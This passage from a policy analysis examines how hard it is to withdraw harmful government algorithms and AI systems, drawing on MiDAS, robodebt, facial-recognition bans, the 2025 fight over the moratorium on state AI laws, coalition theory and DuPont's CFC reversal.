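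Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, uses MiDAS to argue that welfare algorithms easily shift towards policing recipients and rarely shift back. On this account, a single administrative decision started the automated accusations, but undoing them took nine years and $20 million. Reversal generally needs a court order, a new law or a scandal, and costs roughly ten times as much as the original change.

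Dedyaev's explanation is that agencies can count the fraud they catch more easily than the harm they avoid. New York's labour department, for instance, publicized more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" but could not document the figure for state auditors. The uncounted harm is at the same disadvantage as a speculative benefit, even though the harm is already happening.

The evidence for the cost of reversal is thin. Dedyaev scored six American systems on six features, such as the quality of appeals, at a total of fourteen points in time, and did all the scoring alone. Dedyaev chose each system for how it could help test the theory. Only MiDAS was fully reversed, so the estimate of relative cost comes from a single case.

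The comparison is also uneven because it counts adoption as one decision and reversal as everything up to the final payment. But MiDAS took 26 months to build under a contract worth more than $47 million, and the agency stopped the automated findings five months after the first federal lawsuit. Most of the nine years was spent on a dispute about damages, and the $20 million was mainly compensation for harm rather than the cost of turning the system off. Dedyaev also describes MiDAS as a product of the pandemic, which began more than six years after the system launched. That mistake weakens the study's argument that a crisis cannot explain the drift.

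Oregon's decision shows that an agency can reverse course quickly and easily when it has little reason to resist. In Dedyaev's own study, Washington State twice used ordinary legislation to strengthen its support for young people leaving foster care, although it had no punitive system to undo. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, nine years of evaluations, press investigations and federal scrutiny did not change any of the six features of a child-welfare algorithm. These cases seem to support a weaker version of the claim, that an agency wanting to keep a system will usually need outside pressure to give it up, and that criticism from people who cannot compel a change may achieve nothing.

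Government prediction systems differ in who pays for their errors. Los Angeles County uses a similar kind of prediction to offer help to people at risk of homelessness. If the model is wrong, the county may pay to help someone who didn't need it. In Michigan, the claimant paid and the agency's account grew. Dedyaev found no shift towards punishment in Los Angeles over four years, though the county also built in human judgement and outside evaluation.

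### Lawsuits as a substitute for organization

A class action lets a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. It can make a claim worth pursuing when no individual could afford to sue alone.

Teddy Broe, one of the two claimants who remained in the Michigan case, faced a demand for just over $8,000. Suppose a lawsuit costs $2 million and has an even chance of success. Someone with $8,000 at stake expects to gain $4,000 and would not pay for it. A law firm that can combine enough claims to win $20 million and keep 30% of the award would earn $6 million if it won. Its expected fee is $3 million, so it can profitably spend the $2 million itself. In Olson's terms, the firm becomes the large member with enough at stake to act alone. Its fee comes out of the award, so claimants who did nothing still pay their share and cannot free-ride.

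A government or charity pays legal aid lawyers whether or not there is money to win, so they can ask a court to stop a system even when nobody would profit from the case. A legal aid clinic that saw dozens of similar MiDAS letters could also recognize a fault in the system, while a person accused by MiDAS might assume that the error was theirs alone.

Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows the two working together. From 2016, it estimated welfare recipients' income by averaging, much as MiDAS did, and left them to prove that they owed nothing. Redden and colleagues report that debt notices rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In November 2019, a case brought by Victoria Legal Aid established that the method was unlawful, and the government stopped using it that month. A private firm's class action then led to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, mostly refunds and cancelled debts.

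But lawsuits compensate only some of the victims. In Michigan, the class covered people whose money the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015, because the law gave them six months to sue. That left about 8,100 potential claimants. Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 took part in the settlement, or 8% of the 40,000 people accused, although some of the others had already received refunds. Johnson and colleagues note that in Arkansas, three people whose home care an algorithm had cut shared $460,000, while hundreds of others received nothing. The state paid the full amount, with no contribution from the organization that supplied the algorithm.

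A ruling can still help people who never join a case. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can generally claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless another adequate remedy exists. An agency considering another automated system must now consider that it may have to pay for the system's mistakes. The ruling shifts some of the cost of error from claimants to the state, as in Los Angeles.

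Courts are much less useful against a possible catastrophe, because a claimant normally has to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen. Lawsuits can therefore make up for poor organization when the harm is certain, but they do little when the benefit of withdrawing a system is speculative.

### Police facial recognition

A ban can be easier to win than compensation, because a city council can pass one without proof that the technology has injured anyone. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities with bans by the time of their survey. Research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had strengthened the campaigns for these bans by showing that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

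The timing also helped, because many of these bans came before the local police depended on the technology, or at least before they admitted to using it. Coate and Morris's model implies that a police department will fight harder to keep a tool once it has reorganized its investigations around it. Police unions and conservative groups still lobbied against the bans.

Some bans did not last. In July 2021, Virginia began barring local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval. A year later, it allowed them to use it again for specified purposes and with a minimum standard of accuracy. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in July 2022, as murders rose, the council voted to let the police use it to investigate violent crimes.

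The politics had changed in a way that loss aversion and salience would both predict. When crime is rising, a murder victim's family can ask why the police may not use a tool that might find the killer, but a man saved from a false arrest by the ban does not know that it helped him. Virginia and New Orleans moved from a ban to restricted use, which was still stricter than having no rules. Pierson's work on welfare cuts would lead us to expect this kind of compromise.

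Police also found ways around bans that remained in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run facial-recognition searches for them. In 2025, it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of facial-recognition cameras for two years, which went well beyond what the 2022 rules allowed. The department paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared. A ban on one agency is hard to enforce when another organization can use the same system and pass on the results.

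By 2026, the United States still had no national ban on police use of facial recognition, and rules varied by city and state. The European Union has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in public places since February 2025, but it allows exceptions, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, if national law permits them. Since 2019, the general trend has been to regulate police use, though outright bans remain in some places.

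### Why some reforms last

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, argues that passing a law against concentrated interests does not secure the reform, because those interests can return once the public stops paying attention. A reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the old interests or leads people to make investments that depend on it.

Until 1978, a federal board controlled American airlines' fares and decided which of them could fly each route. Congress then phased out these controls and abolished the board. New low-cost airlines entered the market, several established ones failed, and the survivors rebuilt their networks around large hub airports. An airline that wanted the old protection back would have had to persuade Congress to recreate the board, against the wishes of competitors whose business depended on its absence.

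The 1986 tax reform was at least as impressive when it passed. It cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and removed many tax breaks to pay for the cut. But the industries that wanted tax breaks survived, and so did the congressional committees that could grant them. Few people had invested in anything that depended on a simpler tax code. Congress raised the top rate to 31% in 1990 and 39.6% in 1993, and gradually added new breaks.

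Most withdrawals of public AI look more like the tax reform. The facial-recognition bans left the police departments and vendors in place, and no business depended on keeping the technology out. Johnson and colleagues found that after Los Angeles dropped PredPol's crime predictions, the company changed its name to Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. SoundThinking, a larger police-technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's technology in 2023. The federal suspension of Fable 5, which the government soon lifted, also left the old interests intact.

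Patashnik's theory implies that a withdrawal is more likely to last if something replaces the system. A state that replaces an algorithm with trained assessors creates a group of employees who would lose their jobs if the algorithm came back. Their union might defend the change long after the original campaigners had moved on. But the state must pay the assessors every year, and a government short of money will be tempted by a cheaper automated system. The union could also protect a bad replacement as effectively as a good one.

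Michigan now has some of these protections. The 2017 law requires that people decide fraud cases, and the *Bauserman* ruling gives the agency a financial reason to avoid another mass error. But Briscoe reports that the state intends its new system to automate standard procedures so that staff can focus on complex claims. If a later legislature regarded fraud decisions as standard, the people with the most to lose would be future claimants, who do not yet know they will be affected.

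## Coalitions that add organized groups to the side of withdrawal

Campaigners who want a dangerous AI system withdrawn can recruit groups that already have members, money and their own reasons to oppose AI, rather than organize the whole public. The victims of Michigan's fraud-detection system got this kind of help from a legal clinic and the Department of Labor. A general-purpose system such as a leading chatbot has many more organized opponents, but most of them worry about something other than the danger that would justify withdrawing it.

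### Who might join

The table describes a typical American group of each kind. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Group | What it loses to AI | How well organized | Remedy it usually wants | Would withdrawing a dangerous general-purpose system satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Jobs, pay and bargaining power | Very well, with dues and full-time lobbyists | Limits on replacing staff, and a say in how employers use AI | Partly, unless employers switch to another system |
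| Creative workers | Income, and control of their work and voices | Well, through guilds and allied companies | Payment, consent and a ban on imitations | Partly, but it would not pay them for past use |
| Parents' groups | Their children's safety | Small groups that the public trusts | Age limits, safer design and a right to sue | Only if children use that system |
| Neighbours of data centres | Quiet, land and cheap electricity | Well locally, loosely nationally | Stopping the building, moving it, or compensation | No, because the building could run other models |
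| Religious bodies | Little directly; they object on moral grounds | Very well, with regular meetings | Protection of children, work and human dignity | Possibly, if they see the system as a moral danger |
| Security officials | Control over dangerous capabilities | Inside government, with legal powers | Restricted access for others | Partly, since they may want to keep using it |
| Safety organizations | What everyone would lose in a catastrophe | Small and expert, and dependent on donors | Testing, a pause or a prohibition | Yes, though many would want similar systems withdrawn too |

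Only the safety organizations mainly want something close to withdrawal. Most of the other groups want changes that a company could make or pay for without withdrawing the system.

In June 2026, unions and consumer advocates attacked a draft House bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Groups representing creative workers and parents had already backed a different bill. In April, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), listed the Authors Guild, a songwriters' association and ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved parents, among the supporters of her draft law. The list also included film studios and record companies, which can afford far more lobbying than most songwriters.

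Neighbours of data centres mostly fight them in local government. Gradient Flow, a newsletter about AI, describes a township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled because it did not want to keep fighting a much richer opponent. *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that faith leaders wrote to Congress in late 2025 to defend state AI laws.

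Security concerns produced the fastest action, the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But officials soon let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, which suggests they wanted to control the model rather than get rid of it. State governments have since made the same argument. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports that in September the states warned of risks to national security and infrastructure.

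Safety organizations have made the most far-reaching demands. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes an October 2025 statement in which the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and the public strongly supports it.

Campaigners disagree about how to approach these groups. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, argues for starting with prices, wages and electricity bills, because warnings about existential risk often have little to do with people's daily lives. It points to the Netherlands and Chile, where local activism led to pauses in data-centre construction. This is probably good advice about recruiting, but someone who joins a campaign because of a high electricity bill has a reason to stay only until the bill comes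 down.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Groups can support the same law for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described the best-known example in 1983. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed their legal competition for the day. Politicians who voted for these laws could cite the Baptists' respectable reasons while accepting money from the bootleggers.

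A campaign to withdraw an AI system could similarly combine a group that expects to gain financially with one that appears to have no stake. Translators who expected to regain clients would have a reason to fund the campaign, and churches could argue for it publicly without seeming self-interested, even if the two groups never met.

But the partner with money at stake often has more influence over the details. One of Yandle's examples was American air pollution policy in the late 1970s, when new rules effectively required scrubbers on all new coal-fired power stations, even those that burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining interests wanted to stop power companies from switching to western coal. The rules removed much of the reason to switch. An AI law written for a similar alliance might give the creative industries licence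 fees and leave the dangerous system running.

Opponents of regulation also use Yandle's idea. Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* casts people who fear AI as the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. This is a reasonable warning about licensing rules that only large companies can afford to meet. It applies less well to withdrawing a leading system, because the system's maker would lose the most, although a rival might profit.

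### Who pays to build the alliance

Someone still has to find the groups and bring them together, and the groups may free-ride on this work too.

The political scientist Robert Salisbury argued in 1969 that organizations form when an entrepreneur invests in setting one up and offers members benefits in return for their dues. Jack Walker added patrons to this explanation in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983). In his survey of national associations, about nine in ten citizens' groups had received outside money when they began, from sources such as foundations, rich individuals and government agencies. Patrons make it possible to start groups that would be unlikely to form under Olson's theory.

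The Future of Life Institute has acted as a patron for opponents of AI. *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), on the website Intelligibberish, describes a meeting the institute convened, where participants did not know who else was coming. Church leaders sat with union representatives, and progressive organizers sat with media figures close to President Trump. After months of drafting and a second, larger meeting, they had a 30-point platform.

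A patron can therefore save potential allies the work of finding each other. But the patron also chooses whom to invite and what to discuss, and a union leader who signs a platform at a foundation's invitation has not committed the union's members to vote or strike over it. Politicians can probably distinguish groups that only sign a platform from groups that spend their own money on it.

### Policies that create their own supporters

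The first two theories start with existing groups, but Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argued in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015) that a government can also create new ones. A carbon tax has much the same politics as withdrawing AI because it imposes concentrated losses on polluters for a diffuse benefit. Subsidies for wind and solar power, by contrast, create groups of companies and workers that gain from clean energy and so have a reason to support stricter carbon limits later.

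Meckling and colleagues observed that most places with a carbon price had supported renewable energy first. In 2010, oil companies backed a California ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law until unemployment fell, and clean-energy investors helped pay for the campaign that defeated it. The order of the policies is weaker evidence than the California vote, because places with greener voters might adopt both policies and begin with the more popular one.

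Solar companies gain from a withdrawal of coal because they sell a substitute for it. The closest equivalent for AI would be people and firms that can do the work when the system is gone. Companies that test and audit AI systems would support strict testing, but they would lose business from a withdrawal because they earn fees from systems that are in use.

For example, a government could require hospitals to keep enough trained staff to work for a month without AI. Those staff, and the colleges that trained them, would have a reason to defend the rule. Hospitals would also lose less if the government withdrew a system, so the rule would both strengthen support for withdrawal and weaken opposition to it. Hospitals would object to the cost, increasingly so as they came to rely more on AI, so the best time to pass the rule is early.

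### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025, the largest alliance yet against the AI industry formed to protect state AI laws. That May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

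Opposition to the AI moratorium grew mainly after the House vote. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance that ran from Senators Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey, on the left, to religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Unions and more than 100 consumer and children's groups also opposed the moratorium.

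The moratorium's supporters unintentionally added to this list. A provision in that kind of bill has to concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that opponents then warned states that if they regulated AI, they could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of $500 million in new money. This gave even states with no interest in AI a concentrated financial reason to object.

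Cruz almost saved the moratorium by making a deal with Blackburn, its loudest Republican critic. Her main concerns were Tennessee's AI laws and children's safety online, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). The deal shortened the moratorium to five years and tried to exempt laws that protected children or stopped AI tools from copying musicians' voices. It would have satisfied children's safety advocates and musicians but left the rest of the alliance with almost nothing.

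Other opponents persuaded Blackburn that the exemptions were unreliable. Even with them, a state could not have enforced a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. According to The Verge's account, reposted by techyes, the conservative activist Mike Davis told Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original, and the two campaigned against it for 24 hours. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it just after 4 a.m. on July 1.

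That result makes the alliance look stronger than it was. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz also voted to remove the provision, although he said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it had seemed likely to survive a few hours earlier. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, senators had little reason to vote for something unpopular. If Cruz had written better exemptions, the alliance might well have lost.

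### Attempts to revive the moratorium

The industry and the White House have kept trying to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that by November 29, 2026, none of the main attempts had produced a statute.

| Date | Attempt | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | Putting a ban on state AI laws in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out after protests by unions, faith leaders and over 290 state lawmakers |
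| December 2025 | Executive order to sue states over AI laws and withhold some broadband money | In force, but its legal basis is in dispute |
| March 2026 | White House request for a single national standard, and Blackburn's draft law | Neither has become law |
| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| July 2026 | FTC proposal that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Not final |

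The sponsors of the June draft, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also have a bill that would limit new state duties on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so any bill that passes may be much weaker than the moratorium.

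The alliance has been less successful outside Congress. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The act already had critics in Colorado, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Still, opponents can weaken a state law without winning a vote in Congress.

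### Why blocking a law was easier than passing one

This alliance was defending existing laws, so status quo bias helped it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, described a loss when she told Transformer that her first reaction to the moratorium was that it would undo a child-protection law the state had just passed. A campaign to withdraw an AI system has to overcome the same bias.

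The opponents also did not need to agree on what AI law should contain. A governor could oppose the moratorium to protect the state's powers, and a union could oppose it to protect jobs. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticized Blackburn for focusing on the wrong threats, such as child safety, but supported her position on the moratorium. To withdraw a system, allies like these would have to support a single text and get it past every veto point.

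The same groups have done much worse when they have tried to pass laws of their own. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a priority for many parents' groups, in July 2024, but the bill died in the House (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Blackburn was still trying to enact it in 2026. In May 2026, more than 60 of President Trump's allies asked him to have the government vet AI models before release, according to Axios (2026, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*). The order he signed two weeks later made the review voluntary.

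The moratorium is therefore good evidence that a broad alliance can beat the industry in Congress, but it provides little evidence that such an alliance could remove a system from use. It would be more relevant to removal if AI systems needed permits that expired, because removing a system would then mean blocking a renewal.

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

An even more varied group came together on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". In Yandle's terms, they accused it of being a bootlegger who claims to be a Baptist. They said it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, had weakened its safety pledges, and lobbied for regulation that served its own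 interests.

The signers included leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable models, and the head of the Authors Guild also signed. In *Not a safe AI company*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

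They could sign the same text partly because it proposed no policy. Its call to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" could mean anything from refusing to buy the shares to shutting down the company. If the text had also demanded the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, PauseAI would probably have agreed, but Verdon probably would not. Advocates of open models might also have worried that this would set a precedent for withdrawing theirs.

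Each group that joins a coalition makes a shared demand harder to agree on. If six groups each have an independent 80% chance of accepting a proposed remedy, all six will accept it only 26% of the time. Real groups influence each other, and an organizer can rewrite a proposal until more of them accept it, but each rewrite is likely to weaken it.

The statement may still have been useful. Its immediate audience was investors and the public, who did not need draft legislation, and people who have worked together once may find it easier to do so again. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement shows that public figures will sometimes agree on a specific remedy. But that statement concerned superintelligence, which nobody was using, so its signers were not asking anyone to give up a product.

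### How a cheaper remedy can split an alliance

Because most coalition partners want something less than withdrawal, a company can try to satisfy them one at a time. In an invented example, an AI company would lose $20 billion if the government withdrew its system, and three organized partners would each gain $2 billion. The chance of withdrawal is 10% if all three campaign, 4% if two do, 1% if one does, and zero if none do.

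| Partners still campaigning | Chance of withdrawal | Smallest payment that would make one leave | Value to the company if one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4% | $60 million | $600 million |
| 1 | 1% | $20 million | $200 million |

The first partner's departure lowers the chance of withdrawal by six percentage points. That costs the partner 6% of $2 billion, or $120 million, and saves the company 6% of $20 billion, or $1.2 billion. Both gain if the company pays the partner any amount between the two to leave. The next partner then has a smaller chance of winning, so it will leave for less. In total, the company could end the campaign for little more than $200 million, a tenth of the loss it could otherwise expect.

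In this example, the company can outbid any partner that has less at stake than it does. The general public may have more at stake in total, but nobody bargains on its behalf. A company can also offer concessions instead of money. A chatbot maker might offer parents an age limit, or promise a union no dismissals for three years.

Authors who wanted compensation no longer needed a withdrawal to get it after September 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had collected for training. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and Anthropic's models stayed in service. Because the deal settled a legal claim, nobody had to promise to stop campaigning, and the head of the Authors Guild signed the statement against Anthropic a year later.

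Legislators can make the offer instead of the company. Blackburn's 2026 draft combines federal protections for children and creators with limits on state AI laws. Lennett describes this as an attempt to overcome the resistance that had defeated the moratorium. The draft won over many of the moratorium's opponents, including Mike Davis, who had helped defeat the 2025 compromise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had celebrated in December when the attempt to pass the moratorium through the defence bill failed, was also listed as a supporter in April.

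The groups that support the draft have not necessarily abandoned their allies. Blackburn was being consistent, having argued in 2025 that Congress should not override the states until it had protections of its own. The draft also includes a federal programme to test advanced AI for severe risks, and some groups called the draft a starting point for negotiation. But if the draft became law, parents and songwriters would have much of what they wanted and less reason to spend money on other groups' demands.

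Neighbours of data centres may be the easiest to satisfy, because a company can build somewhere else or offer the town more money. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft expected to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026 to Mount Pleasant, a Wisconsin village of around 28,000 people, or about $700 per resident. Larger payments do not always work, because residents who distrust a company may see them as an attempt to buy their consent.

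Congress was considering a modest remedy of this kind just before the 2026 elections. News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass by then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Even a stronger version, which might have helped people with high bills a lot, would have done nothing about a dangerous model.

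A remedy short of withdrawal is sometimes better. If new safeguards make a system safe, there is no reason to withdraw it, and the coalition partners who accept them have helped everyone. The coalition fails when a partner accepts a remedy that solves its own problem but leaves everyone else in danger.

Campaigners could reduce this risk by asking partners to support a general power to suspend AI systems instead of the withdrawal of one system. Parents might want a regulator to use the power against a chatbot that harms children, and security officials might want it used against a model that helps hackers. Both groups would then have a reason to keep supporting the power after their first complaint was settled. Unions and neighbours of data centres would gain less from it, so campaigners would probably have to offer them something else.

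## Coalitions that divide the groups that would lose

Campaigners for a withdrawal can also try to divide the companies that would fight it. A company may stay neutral, or even support the withdrawal, if it expects to gain from a competitor's loss. Whether it expects to gain depends largely on how many systems the government wants to withdraw.

### How scope changes the incentives of rivals

In an invented example, five AI companies each earn $10 billion a year from similar systems. When a government withdraws a system, its customers stop spending a fifth of what they spent on it and divide the rest equally among the remaining companies.

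| Companies that lose their system | Loss for each | Gain for each remaining company | Net loss to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 2 | $10 billion | $5.3 billion | $4 billion |
| 4 | $10 billion | $32 billion | $8 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | No company remains | $50 billion |

The industry's loss rises slowly until the government withdraws the last system, when it jumps from $8 billion to $50 billion. If a withdrawal spares even one company, that company has a strong reason to support it. The table overstates the survivor's gain, because one company probably couldn't find enough computing power to serve all the companies' customers.

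Each rival also has to consider whether its own system will be withdrawn next. If one company's system were withdrawn for a year, a rival would gain $2 billion. That gain would outweigh the risk from the precedent unless the order raised the rival's own chance of a year-long withdrawal by more than 20 percentage points. But an 18-day suspension, like the one in June 2026, would bring the rival only about $99 million, and a one-point increase in that chance would cancel the gain. Rivals may therefore be more worried than pleased by a short suspension.

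### What rivals did in June 2026

OpenAI had reasons to welcome the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The day before the order, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make some. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI had also profited from Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that OpenAI signed its own deal hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

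OpenAI's response in June was more guarded. Dong Jing's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) relays messages to OpenAI's staff that the technology publication The Information had obtained. General counsel Che Chang told employees not to coordinate a response with Anthropic or other labs, because antitrust rules applied. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said OpenAI had stressed to the government that building AI required talented people from all over the world.

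OpenAI needed foreign researchers as much as Anthropic did. According to the same article, officials had earlier considered restricting foreign employees' access to advanced models at AI companies generally, though the idea was not included in the president's executive order. OpenAI thus defended the interest it shared with Anthropic but did not defend Anthropic's models.

The White House soon followed this precedent with OpenAI, pressing it to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that the company released the model to the public on July 9, after what it called a green light from the government.

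Investors seem to have expected some of the benefit to go abroad. Traders Union's *Anthropic block puts OpenAI, Google and Meta on alert* reports that shares in Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, jumped 33%. The jump doesn't show that customers actually switched, and few businesses would have had time to change supplier in 18 days.

Anthropic was no more eager to help its competitors. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic was the only major lab that had not signed an industry letter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Constantin points out that Anthropic had made much the same argument as the letter when Fable 5 was banned. Anthropic sells access to its models without publishing their weights, so restrictions on open models would mostly hurt other companies.

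Rival companies will probably stay silent about a campaign to withdraw an AI product more often than they will support it. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) predicted that the technology industry would resist Washington's attempts at control. A government would have to offer a company something better than the chance to win a competitor's customers before the company would support withdrawing a product that it also sells.

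### How DuPont came to support limits on its own product

DuPont, an American chemical company, made such a change in the 1980s. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

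In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Because the chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research and warned that related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. Some of its customers acted without waiting for the research. In 1975, Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, and other large companies followed.

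The United States then banned most CFC aerosols, effective 1978. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, notes that cheap alternatives such as pump sprays already existed. But American CFC producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, while European producers kept selling.

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the restrictions to other uses, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together producers and their customers. The alliance hardly needed to fight the proposal, because the Reagan administration disliked regulation and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes.

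In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. CFC use was growing again, and in 1986 two DuPont scientists concluded that continued growth would destroy a significant amount of ozone. DuPont also expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing. That September, it announced its support for a worldwide limit on emissions.

The change made commercial sense, because CFCs had become a poor business. The aerosol ban had left producers with too many factories, and prices had not risen faster than inflation for more than a decade. Producers expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. In an invented example, a producer that sells 100 units of CFCs at $1 each with a 5% profit margin earns $5, while one that sells only 40 units of a substitute at $6 each with a 15% margin earns $36. But customers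 would not pay $6 while they could still buy CFCs for $1, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

DuPont also needed the limits to apply to its foreign competitors. Greenpeace's critical history, *Du Pont*, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Another purely American ban would have sent customers to Europe again. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes DuPont's policy as a way to encourage rules that raised its rivals' costs.

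Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits DuPont with single-handedly destroying the industry's united front. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more cautious DuPont, which first worked to win over its customers and published its new position only after the alliance had announced its own. The split was therefore mainly between American companies and European producers, who suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. Buyers had little reason to resist, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator.

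In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve CFC production and use by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join. The following March, an international panel reported that ozone loss was already occurring over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of these chemicals.

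DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed part of the extra profit from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning, instead of waiting for a DuPont replacement. An AI company considering a similar change could not be sure that legislators would let it keep the reward.

### Whether substitutes or regulation came first

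On one account, the treaty succeeded because the industry already had substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that American manufacturers had begun to move to safe alternatives, so an agreement was largely in their interest. If so, people campaigning to withdraw an AI system may have to wait until its makers have a substitute to sell.

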